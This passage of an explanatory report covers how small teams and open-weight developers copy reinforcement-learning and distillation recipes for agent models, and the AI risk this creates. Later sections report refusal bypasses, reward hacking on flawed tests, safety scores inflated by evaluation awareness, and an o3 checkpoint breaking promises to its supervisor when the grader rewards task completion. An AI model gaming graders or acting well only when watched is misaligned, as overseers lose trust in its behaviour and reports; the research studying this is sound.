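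NVIDIA also found that it could not simply merge teachers from very different training pipelines. It first had to fine-tune the student lightly on examples from the teachers' own training data. After merging, the student scored 46.7 on GDPval with this warm-up and 35.3 without it, and 44.4 and 33.0 respectively on BrowseComp. NVIDIA doesn't give scores for the warm-up alone, so ordinary imitation may account for much of these gains.

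The published advice conflicts here as well. NVIDIA tried matching the teacher's full distribution, as DeepSeek does, and got consistently worse results on some agent benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) reports the opposite for a small document-reading model, which did better when it matched several likely tokens at each point. *Micius-Flash* (2026) reports merging four teachers with forward KL over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. A team starting now would probably have to test these options on its own models.

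NVIDIA used the method again in October, for a model described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). In the first merging stage, four specialist models supervised 90% of the training, and an earlier copy of the student supervised the other 10% to limit drift. Merging ran on 128 servers with GB200 chips, while a whole Tmax run needs eight servers. The smaller Lightning model had no merging stage.

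### Developers that took other routes

Z.ai trained GLM-5, released in February 2026, with fine-tuning, then RL for reasoning, then RL for agent tasks, then RL for general conversation. *GLM-5* (2026) also describes a final stage of on-policy distillation, although Lambert described the recipe as having none. This stage uses the model's own checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers to restore skills that later stages had eroded. The formula is nearly the same as the one Xiaomi uses to merge parallel runs.

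Moonshot AI fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) on text, then trained it with RL on text and images together. The model's main novelty is that it divides up its own work. According to *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* (2026), Moonshot trained an orchestrator to create sub-agents, give them tasks and combine their results. Moonshot kept the sub-agents' weights frozen because otherwise a correct answer might reflect either good planning or one sub-agent's luck.

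At first the orchestrator tended to do everything itself, so Moonshot rewarded it for creating sub-agents. This encouraged it to create many sub-agents for no good reason, which Moonshot discouraged by also rewarding finished subtasks. By the end of training, Moonshot had reduced both extra rewards to zero, leaving only the reward for success on the task.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a simpler way to merge three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding agents, and one for helpfulness and safety. Microsoft fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' saved attempts, then ran a short final stage of RL. It found that using attempts from several late checkpoints worked better than using only those from the last one, probably because the attempts were more varied.

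Microsoft used the same technique to recover from collapsed RL runs. The damage had often built up over many steps before a collapse, so going back to a recent checkpoint didn't help. Microsoft instead fine-tuned a fresh copy of the underlying model on about a million of the run's successful attempts, then continued RL from there.

MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, which suggests that a developer can get strong results without MOPD. Timbers said it wasn't clear to him how much better on-policy distillation is than fine-tuning on saved attempts. These models differ in almost everything else, so comparing their scores wouldn't show how much the choice of method matters. A fair test would merge the same specialists into the same student with each method.

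Although the method was simple, Microsoft's largest RL job used 4,864 GB300 chips, 76 times as many chips as a Tmax run. Microsoft used 4,096 of its chips only to generate attempts.

These developers have also adopted corrections that outsiders published in 2025. Z.ai uses DAPO's two clipping limits, 0.2 and 0.28. Microsoft averages the loss over tokens, citing DAPO, and adjusts the upper limit during training to keep the model's output from becoming too uniform or too random. Developers and outsiders have therefore learned from each other, and a group that learned RL from the open replications would recognize most of each specialist's training.

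### Olmo 3 and the size of the team

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, ten months after R1, and published its data and code as well as its weights. Olmo 3's three training stages come from Tülu 3, a recipe Ai2 had published two months before R1. The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers and needs no separate reward model. Ai2 made these pairs cheaply by taking the better answer from a larger model and the worse one from a smaller model in the same family.

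Most leading developers have dropped DPO. Lambert guesses that Ai2 still benefited from it because much of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came from Qwen and DeepSeek models, whose answers were quite unlike what Ai2's base model would have written. This left flaws for DPO to correct. A company that generates its examples with its own specialist models has fewer such flaws. Timbers suspects that developers dropped DPO partly because of fashion, since few have tested the change carefully.

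Lambert and Timbers' point that staffing shapes the recipe applies especially to specialist models, because a company can assign each one to a separate team and add teams as it adds domains, while Ai2 had no extra teams to assign.

NVIDIA's experience unexpectedly supports them. NVIDIA says the mismatch that made the warm-up necessary arose because it had developed the teachers and the student in parallel, with many teachers using their own fine-tuning data. A small team might avoid this problem by training its specialists one after another from the same model, though that would take longer.

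NVIDIA could make this easier to study by releasing more of its models. Its list of released checkpoints includes the base model, the finished model and a reward model, but not the specialist teachers. Lambert and Timbers want NVIDIA to publish some of these teachers, along with the student model as it was just before merging. An academic group could then experiment with the merging step without first paying for ten RL runs. This would cost little because the models already exist.

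### Companies that train on someone else's base

Cursor, which made a popular coding tool, sits between the small labs and the leading developers. It started its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, and trained it further with large-scale RL. Its reports, as *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* summarizes them, disclose a good deal about the method:

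- **Algorithm.** Cursor used a variant of GRPO without the divisions by length and by standard deviation, the two changes that Dr. GRPO had introduced. No task appeared twice.
- **Harness.** The model trained with the same tools and prompts that customers use, on a copy of Cursor's production system.
- **Long tasks.** When its context fills up, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The final reward applies to the summaries too, so training favours those that keep the important details.
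- **Customer data.** Cursor turned users' reactions into rewards, trained on them, tested the new version and released it. The whole cycle took about five hours.

Another company could copy most of this, but not Cursor's customers. Cursor's internal test set has a median change of 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench, and its requests are shorter and vaguer. Rewards from real use also had faults, and at one point the model learned from them to emit broken tool calls.

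Lambert says that Cursor also combined on-policy distillation with verifiable rewards to train Composer. If so, a company without its own pre-trained model was using a version of this method in 2026, the year it appeared.

Chroma, which develops search software, did something similar on a much smaller scale. It fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B on searches by Kimi K2.5, then trained it by RL with eight attempts at each of 128 queries per update. The model learned to remove documents from its context when it no longer needed them. When Chroma rewarded only the final result, the model ended up making one broad search and stopping, so Chroma also rewarded it for every relevant document it found. The finished model matched far larger ones at finding documents and ran about ten times as fast.

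Both cases fit the base-model view, since neither company could have started without a free model. They also count against its stronger form. Anyone could download Kimi K2.5, but turning it into Composer 2 took Cursor's training system and data.

### How far behind outsiders are

The time from a method's first publication to a rebuild depends heavily on what counts as one:

| Method | Published | Rebuilt by | Lag |
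|---|---|---|---|
| RL on a 32-billion-parameter base | R1, January 2025 | DAPO, March 2025 | 2 months |
| A full reasoning model | R1, January 2025 | Olmo 3, November 2025 | 10 months |
| MOPD in a very large model | MiMo-V2-Flash, January 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | 5 months |
| MOPD in a small model | MiMo-V2-Flash, January 2026 | OvisOCR3, October 2026 | 9 months or less |

The third row is the most technically impressive, but NVIDIA is one of the richest companies in the world and pre-trained the model on 20 trillion tokens, so the result shows how fast a large company can follow and publish. NVIDIA wasn't alone. By June, *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also listed Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as models built along similar lines.

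OvisOCR3 is closer to what a small lab could afford, with teachers of 4 billion parameters and a student of 0.8 billion, but reading documents is far easier to set up than running agents. The know-how view would be best supported if an academic or non-profit group merged specialist models for several kinds of agent work. Ai2 had not done this by summer 2026. A rebuild by the end of 2026 would match the roughly ten months that Olmo 3 took, and a much later one would suggest that the lag is growing.

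All these lags are measured from publication. A closed developer may have used a method for months before anyone described it, so the true lag behind the frontier may be longer by an unknown amount.

Benchmark scores give a second estimate. A clean comparison would test small-team, open-weight and closed models in one harness with the same time and token limits. The published scores come from different set-ups:

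| Model | Type | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-Agent, 32B | Small team | 26.2 | 54.0 | – |
| Tmax, 9B | Small team | 33.0 | 55.3 | – |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Open-weight developer | – | 73.4 | 45.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open-weight developer | 54.0 | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| Kimi K2.5, single agent | Open-weight developer | – | – | 60.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Closed | – | – | 77.9 |

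The small-team models scored 16 to 28 points below the large open-weight ones in 2026, and the best open-weight model in the table scored 17 points below a closed one. These gaps are rough, because the harness alone can change scores by that much. Kimi K2.5 reached 78.4% on BrowseComp when it could use sub-agents, slightly above GPT-5.2 Pro. The scores of Tmax's untrained model on Terminal-Bench Lite differed by up to 20 points between harnesses. The gap between open-weight and closed models could therefore be close to zero or much larger than 17 points. It also dates from early 2026, and both sides have released stronger models since.

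On Terminal-Bench, Tmax's model scored 21.0% before RL and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 34.5%, so about two thirds of the final 21-point gap existed before either team began RL. The starting points aren't equivalent, because Alibaba had already post-trained Tmax's model, but the comparison suggests that small teams lack strong starting models more than they lack RL skill.

A strong starting model can close much of the gap in a single domain. T1's 64.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is higher than Nemotron 3 Ultra's score on the earlier version of the benchmark, though NVIDIA's model is meant for many other tasks.

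### The dispute over training on closed models' outputs

These lags would mean less if open-weight developers had kept up by copying closed models. In January 2025, media reports said that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. According to Gibney, DeepSeek told the *Nature* paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models.

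Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Her endorsement is fair but limited, because outsiders can't check the claim without the training data.

If the charge were true, R1's scores would be weaker evidence of DeepSeek's skill at RL, because some of R1's ability would have come from OpenAI. The evidence that outsiders know how to do RL would hardly change, because Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO matched DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter result by RL on a base model, without first fine-tuning it on anyone's reasoning examples.

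MAI-Thinking-1 is newer evidence that a developer can train a reasoning model without such copying. Microsoft AI says that it used no distillation from other companies' models, tried to remove AI-written text from its pre-training data, and began RL with a model that had never been trained on reasoning transcripts. Like DeepSeek's denial, these claims rest on the company's word. Training also took thousands of chips, so the result doesn't show that a small team could manage without a stronger model to learn from.

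Developers can also use another company's model to choose problems, which doesn't require imitating its answers. Z.ai selected problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could, so it had evidence that the problems were solvable. Timbers suspects that Chinese developers both merge their own specialist models and distil from leading closed models, but he offered no evidence of the distillation.

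Open-weight developers openly train on the outputs of one another's models. DeepSeek V4 models generated about 37 billion of the 40 billion tokens that NVIDIA used to fine-tune its reasoning teacher, and Olmo 3 was also trained on outputs from Qwen and DeepSeek models. Outsiders can therefore follow quickly partly because they can download good teacher models. If those developers stopped releasing their weights, other teams would still have the written recipes but would find it much harder to get started.

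MOPD makes downloadable teachers even more valuable because it needs the teacher's probability for every token the student wrote, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. A developer could fine-tune a specialist on a closed model's answers and use that specialist as a teacher, but it could not use the closed model directly.

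## What the spread of this know-how changes for AI risk

A recipe that helps a university train a coding agent would also help someone train an agent to break into computer networks. The worry is that publishing such recipes makes a catastrophe more likely, whether through a major cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, or an agent that its developer can't control. Written out in steps, it looks like this:

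1. Skill in training agents used to limit who could build them.
2. Published recipes now supply enough of that skill.
3. The agents people can build with it are capable enough to do serious harm.
4. Some of the people who build them will leave out safeguards.
5. So the spread of the know-how makes a catastrophe more likely.

The conclusion also depends on these people having no other way to do as much harm. Anyone can already download a strong open-weight model that a large company has trained as an agent. Training skill adds to the risk only if it lets people do something they couldn't do with that model as it stands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this added risk the marginal risk.

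### Tacit knowledge, in bombs and in agents

Skill was certainly one limit on replication. Working only from DeepSeek's formula, the DAPO team at first fell well short of DeepSeek's score, but it closed the gap within two months. Secrecy didn't prevent replication for long either, since DeepSeek matched o1 four months after OpenAI released it.

The strongest argument that a lack of skill still holds people back comes from the history of nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, which resides in people and not in "words, equations, or diagrams". If designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented the bomb, and anyone who wanted it back would have to do something close to reinventing it. In a summary for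 The Independent, they wrote that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

Training an agent is similar. The formula fits on one line, but Wang's group still spent most of its effort on sandboxes, crashes and invalid gradients. The comparison fails in other ways, though.

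Spinardi and MacKenzie define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (cited in *Learning to build the bomb*, Physics Today). Most of what DeepSeek left out in January 2025 could be formulated explicitly but had not been. Other groups have since published clipping limits, the 32-bit fix and much else, and shared software applies some of these corrections even for users who don't know about them.

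The key materials are also harder to control for AI agents than for nuclear weapons. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country needs to build a bomb besides the will to do so, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, institutions that can run a large construction project, and a test site. Governments can guard uranium, but the closest equivalent for an agent is a strong base model, which Alibaba releases for free.

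Agent training is also much easier to test than a bomb design. A bomb designer gets few full tests, if any, while a Tmax run scores 128,000 attempts and a failed run costs around $10,000, so a patient team can replace a lot of experience with trial and error. The know-how would be lost only if people stopped practising it, and more people are learning to train agents every month.

The nuclear case has its own counterexample, which Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes. In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a design but never had to build it, so the experiment didn't test the practical skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind.

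For agents, then, a lack of tacit knowledge seems to delay a team by months, or less if it can hire somebody who has done the work before. The first two steps of the argument are therefore roughly right for simple recipes, but weaker for the full pipelines of the leading developers, which no small group has yet rebuilt.

### Which agents are capable enough to matter

Most agents that small teams have trained from published recipes are too weak to be frightening. Tmax's 9-billion-parameter model, for example, fails two thirds of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Large open-weight models are more worrying. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier.

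AISI also tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Real networks would be harder, because the simulated ones have no active defenders. AISI can't tell whether models stall because they lack hacking skill or because they can't sustain a long plan. If the problem is planning, agentic RL is the obvious way to fix it, which would make the published recipes directly relevant to the risk.

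It is unclear how much outsiders could add to such a model. The Tmax recipe barely improved a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that Alibaba had already trained well. The T1 team made a larger model much better at command-line work, but needed thousands of its own tasks to do so. These results suggest that training skill adds most in areas the original developer neglected or deliberately avoided. A malicious group would still have to create training tasks for such an area, along with working checks for them.

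OpenAI tested for something like this by adversarially fine-tuning its open-weight gpt-oss models, and reported that they stayed below its thresholds for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That is reassuring about those models, which date from August 2025. But the value of such a test depends on how capable an attacker the developer imitates, and the public recipes for training agents have improved a lot since then. A developer who runs the test today should assume that the attacker knows the methods in *Tmax*.

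### Missing safeguards

People who want a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests don't need RL, because ordinary fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot benchmark in which "abliterated" models (open-weight models altered to stop refusing) had almost no guardrails. AISI's testers had little trouble even with unaltered models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, they got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

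Some people will run agents without safeguards, but the spread of RL recipes contributes little to this. Closed models also only partly prevent it. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

The recipes matter more for people who leave out safeguards unintentionally. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Microsoft all included some safety training in their pipelines, but the simple recipe that outsiders copied has none.

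The data sets have the same gap. Zhang and colleagues compare nine data sets for training reasoning models by imitation, and seven contain only reasoning problems. Fine-tuning a base model on one of those seven gives it few if any examples of refusing a harmful request. This hardly matters for a model that solves competition problems, but it matters more when a team trains an agent with command-line access the same way.

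Developers who do include safety data can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. In work Ai2 described in September 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, found that preference training had made Olmo 3 better in general but more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to training pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer didn't. This happened in Olmo's DPO stage, so it is weak evidence about RL's effects.

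RL seems to make safety harder to measure. *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, from Goodfire and AISI, found that models score better on safety tests when they say in their reasoning that someone may be testing them. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* tracks these remarks across Olmo's saved checkpoints. They were almost absent during pre-training (about 1%), rose with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with DPO and rose again with RL. Two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model differ only in about three extra weeks of RL, and the later one makes such remarks roughly twice as often. A team's safety scores could therefore improve after more RL even if the model is no safer.

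### How weak tests reward shortcuts

An automatic test rewards any solution that passes, including a shortcut, and most of Tmax's original tests were too weak. A model that exploits one bad test is a nuisance, but the larger question is whether it learns to cheat more generally.

Some evidence suggests that learning to cheat in training can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an open collection of programming problems with 26 kinds of deliberate flaw in the checkers. Some are trivial, such as accepting any program that contains a particular comment, while others let the submitted code change the inputs used to grade it. After fine-tuning on some of the flaws, OpenAI's gpt-oss models exploited others they hadn't trained on more often than before, whether or not the prompt asked them to. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward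 Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model also began to misbehave on broader tests as it learned to cheat during RL.

A model can also reason about its grader without cheating. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) separates reward hacking from reward-seeking, which is reasoning about what would score well and then acting on it. For example, a model might consider faking a test result, conclude that a grader would probably notice, and do the work properly. That model is a reward-seeker but not a reward hacker, and it behaves well only as long as it expects somebody to check.

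Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to measure this. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed the two. They didn't simply put this in the prompt, because the model might have disbelieved it or recognized a test. Then they gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. They did this with an early and a late checkpoint from a training run for OpenAI's o3, without any safety training:

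| What the documents describe | Early checkpoint breaks promise | Late checkpoint breaks promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader wants the task finished, leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader wants honesty, leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

A model that followed its developers would break the promise more often in the second case, but the late checkpoint broke it less often. Before reading any documents, it had broken the promise about 87% of the time. Learning that the company's leaders wanted honesty barely changed that rate, while learning that the grader favored honesty greatly reduced it.

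This result comes from one task, and the checkpoints are not the model that OpenAI released. On 14 other programming tests the same trend appeared on average, but its strength varied a good deal. The most worrying number here for a team training on weak tests comes from versions of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. Højmark and colleagues found that these versions' behaviour moved towards the grader's supposed preferences by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

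### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out a toy model of how the habit could spread. Suppose the model reasons about its grader in a share $p$ of its attempts and earns an average reward of $s$ when it does and $l$ when it doesn't. Its expected reward is

$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

If $p$ is a logistic function of some internal quantity, training pushes on that quantity in proportion to $p(1-p)(s-l)$. With $p$ at 1%, $s$ at 0.6 and $l$ at 0.4, the push is only about 0.002. The model may well learn to do the task properly first, which would remove the advantage. But thinking about the grader could help in every environment, while knowing how to fix a particular kind of bug helps in only a few. If the habit of thinking about the grader carries over perfectly among 100 environments, the pushes add up to about 0.2.

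The post includes a warning not to take its details seriously. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

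If that is right, today's small-team recipes are relatively unlikely to produce reward-seekers because each covers one broad kind of task. Combining several domains in one model would be the change most likely to produce them, and it is also what outsiders would most like to learn from the leading developers.

### What openness lets outsiders check

Only OpenAI and its partners can rerun the o3 experiment, because nobody else has the checkpoints. Olmo 3 comes with checkpoints from before and after RL, so vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on it during a training course and did not find the effect. One negative result on a model with a presumably much smaller RL run doesn't cast much doubt on the original, and the toy model would predict it. But it shows that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking, and vigji published the code,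 the documents and every test output for others to check.

Several other studies here needed the same kind of access. Ai2's *Olmo 3* promises "full traceability back to training data", and this traceability let Goodfire find individual bad examples and test the effect of changing them. Goodfire's method also showed that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, a change nobody would have thought to look for. The story is harmless, but a developer who tests only for expected problems would miss a harmful change that was just as unexpected.

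Outsiders have also rebuilt closed experiments. Anthropic had trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward models and hide that it was doing so, then had four teams try to uncover the hidden aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version that anyone can use to practise such audits (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

Openness also reduces dependence on a few companies. A provider can change or withdraw a hosted model, but it can't take back weights that somebody has downloaded. Most open recipes still start from Alibaba's models, though, so this independence is incomplete.

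The most useful releases for safety research have been data, checkpoints and training code for a middling model, while the hacking results that concern AISI come from the weights of very strong models. Keeping training methods secret would therefore greatly hinder safety researchers but do fairly little to stop an attacker.

### Withholding weights and withholding methods

A developer can keep weights private, offer them only through a hosted service, or release them in stages to larger groups. It can also attach a licence, but that stops only people who respect it. Once a model is public, sites such as Hugging Face can remove it, which deters casual users but not determined ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no one can recall all the copies after a public release.

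A published method is even harder to control, because there is no file to remove. People can reimplement it from memory, and other groups may discover it independently, as outsiders did with much of what DeepSeek had left out. R1's weights are as capable today as in January 2025, but anyone can apply the method, with the corrections published that year, to each stronger base model that comes out.

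Official assessments have focused on model weights. In its discussion of open models, the 2026 report mentions shared training code and data as a further benefit and attributes the risks to the weights. It estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones. It also warns that judging each release by its marginal risk can mislead, because small increases compound. If each of ten releases raised the risk by a seemingly acceptable 5%, the total increase would be 63%. The same reasoning applies to recipes, because each adds little to the one before.

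*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the wide spread of open-weight models as inevitable. It recommends making models harder to tamper with and testing them after malicious fine-tuning. The most promising protection against tampering is to filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data, which the 2026 report describes as ten times as effective against adversarial fine-tuning as defences added later. This fits the evidence that RL mostly strengthens what a base model can already do. If the base model lacks dangerous knowledge, an attacker's RL has little to strengthen, though an agent that can search the web may find some of that knowledge there.

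*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how effective safeguards for open-weight models will be and how much risk these models add beyond that of closed models. It also notes that developers currently have little incentive to be transparent about how they manage the risk.

Training environments have received less attention than weights, but they may be the part of an agent recipe most worth controlling. An environment that teaches a dangerous skill takes time and money to build, and its owner can keep it private or sell it only to vetted customers. Withholding it would leave the general recipe open to everyone. A capable group could still build its own, but the experience of small teams suggests that good tasks are harder to get than a good algorithm.

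Other defences don't depend on how an attacker got a model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and hospitals and utilities can keep offline backups. AISI regards the months before open models catch up with closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. The 2026 report lists many such measures but finds little concrete evidence of how well most of them work against AI.
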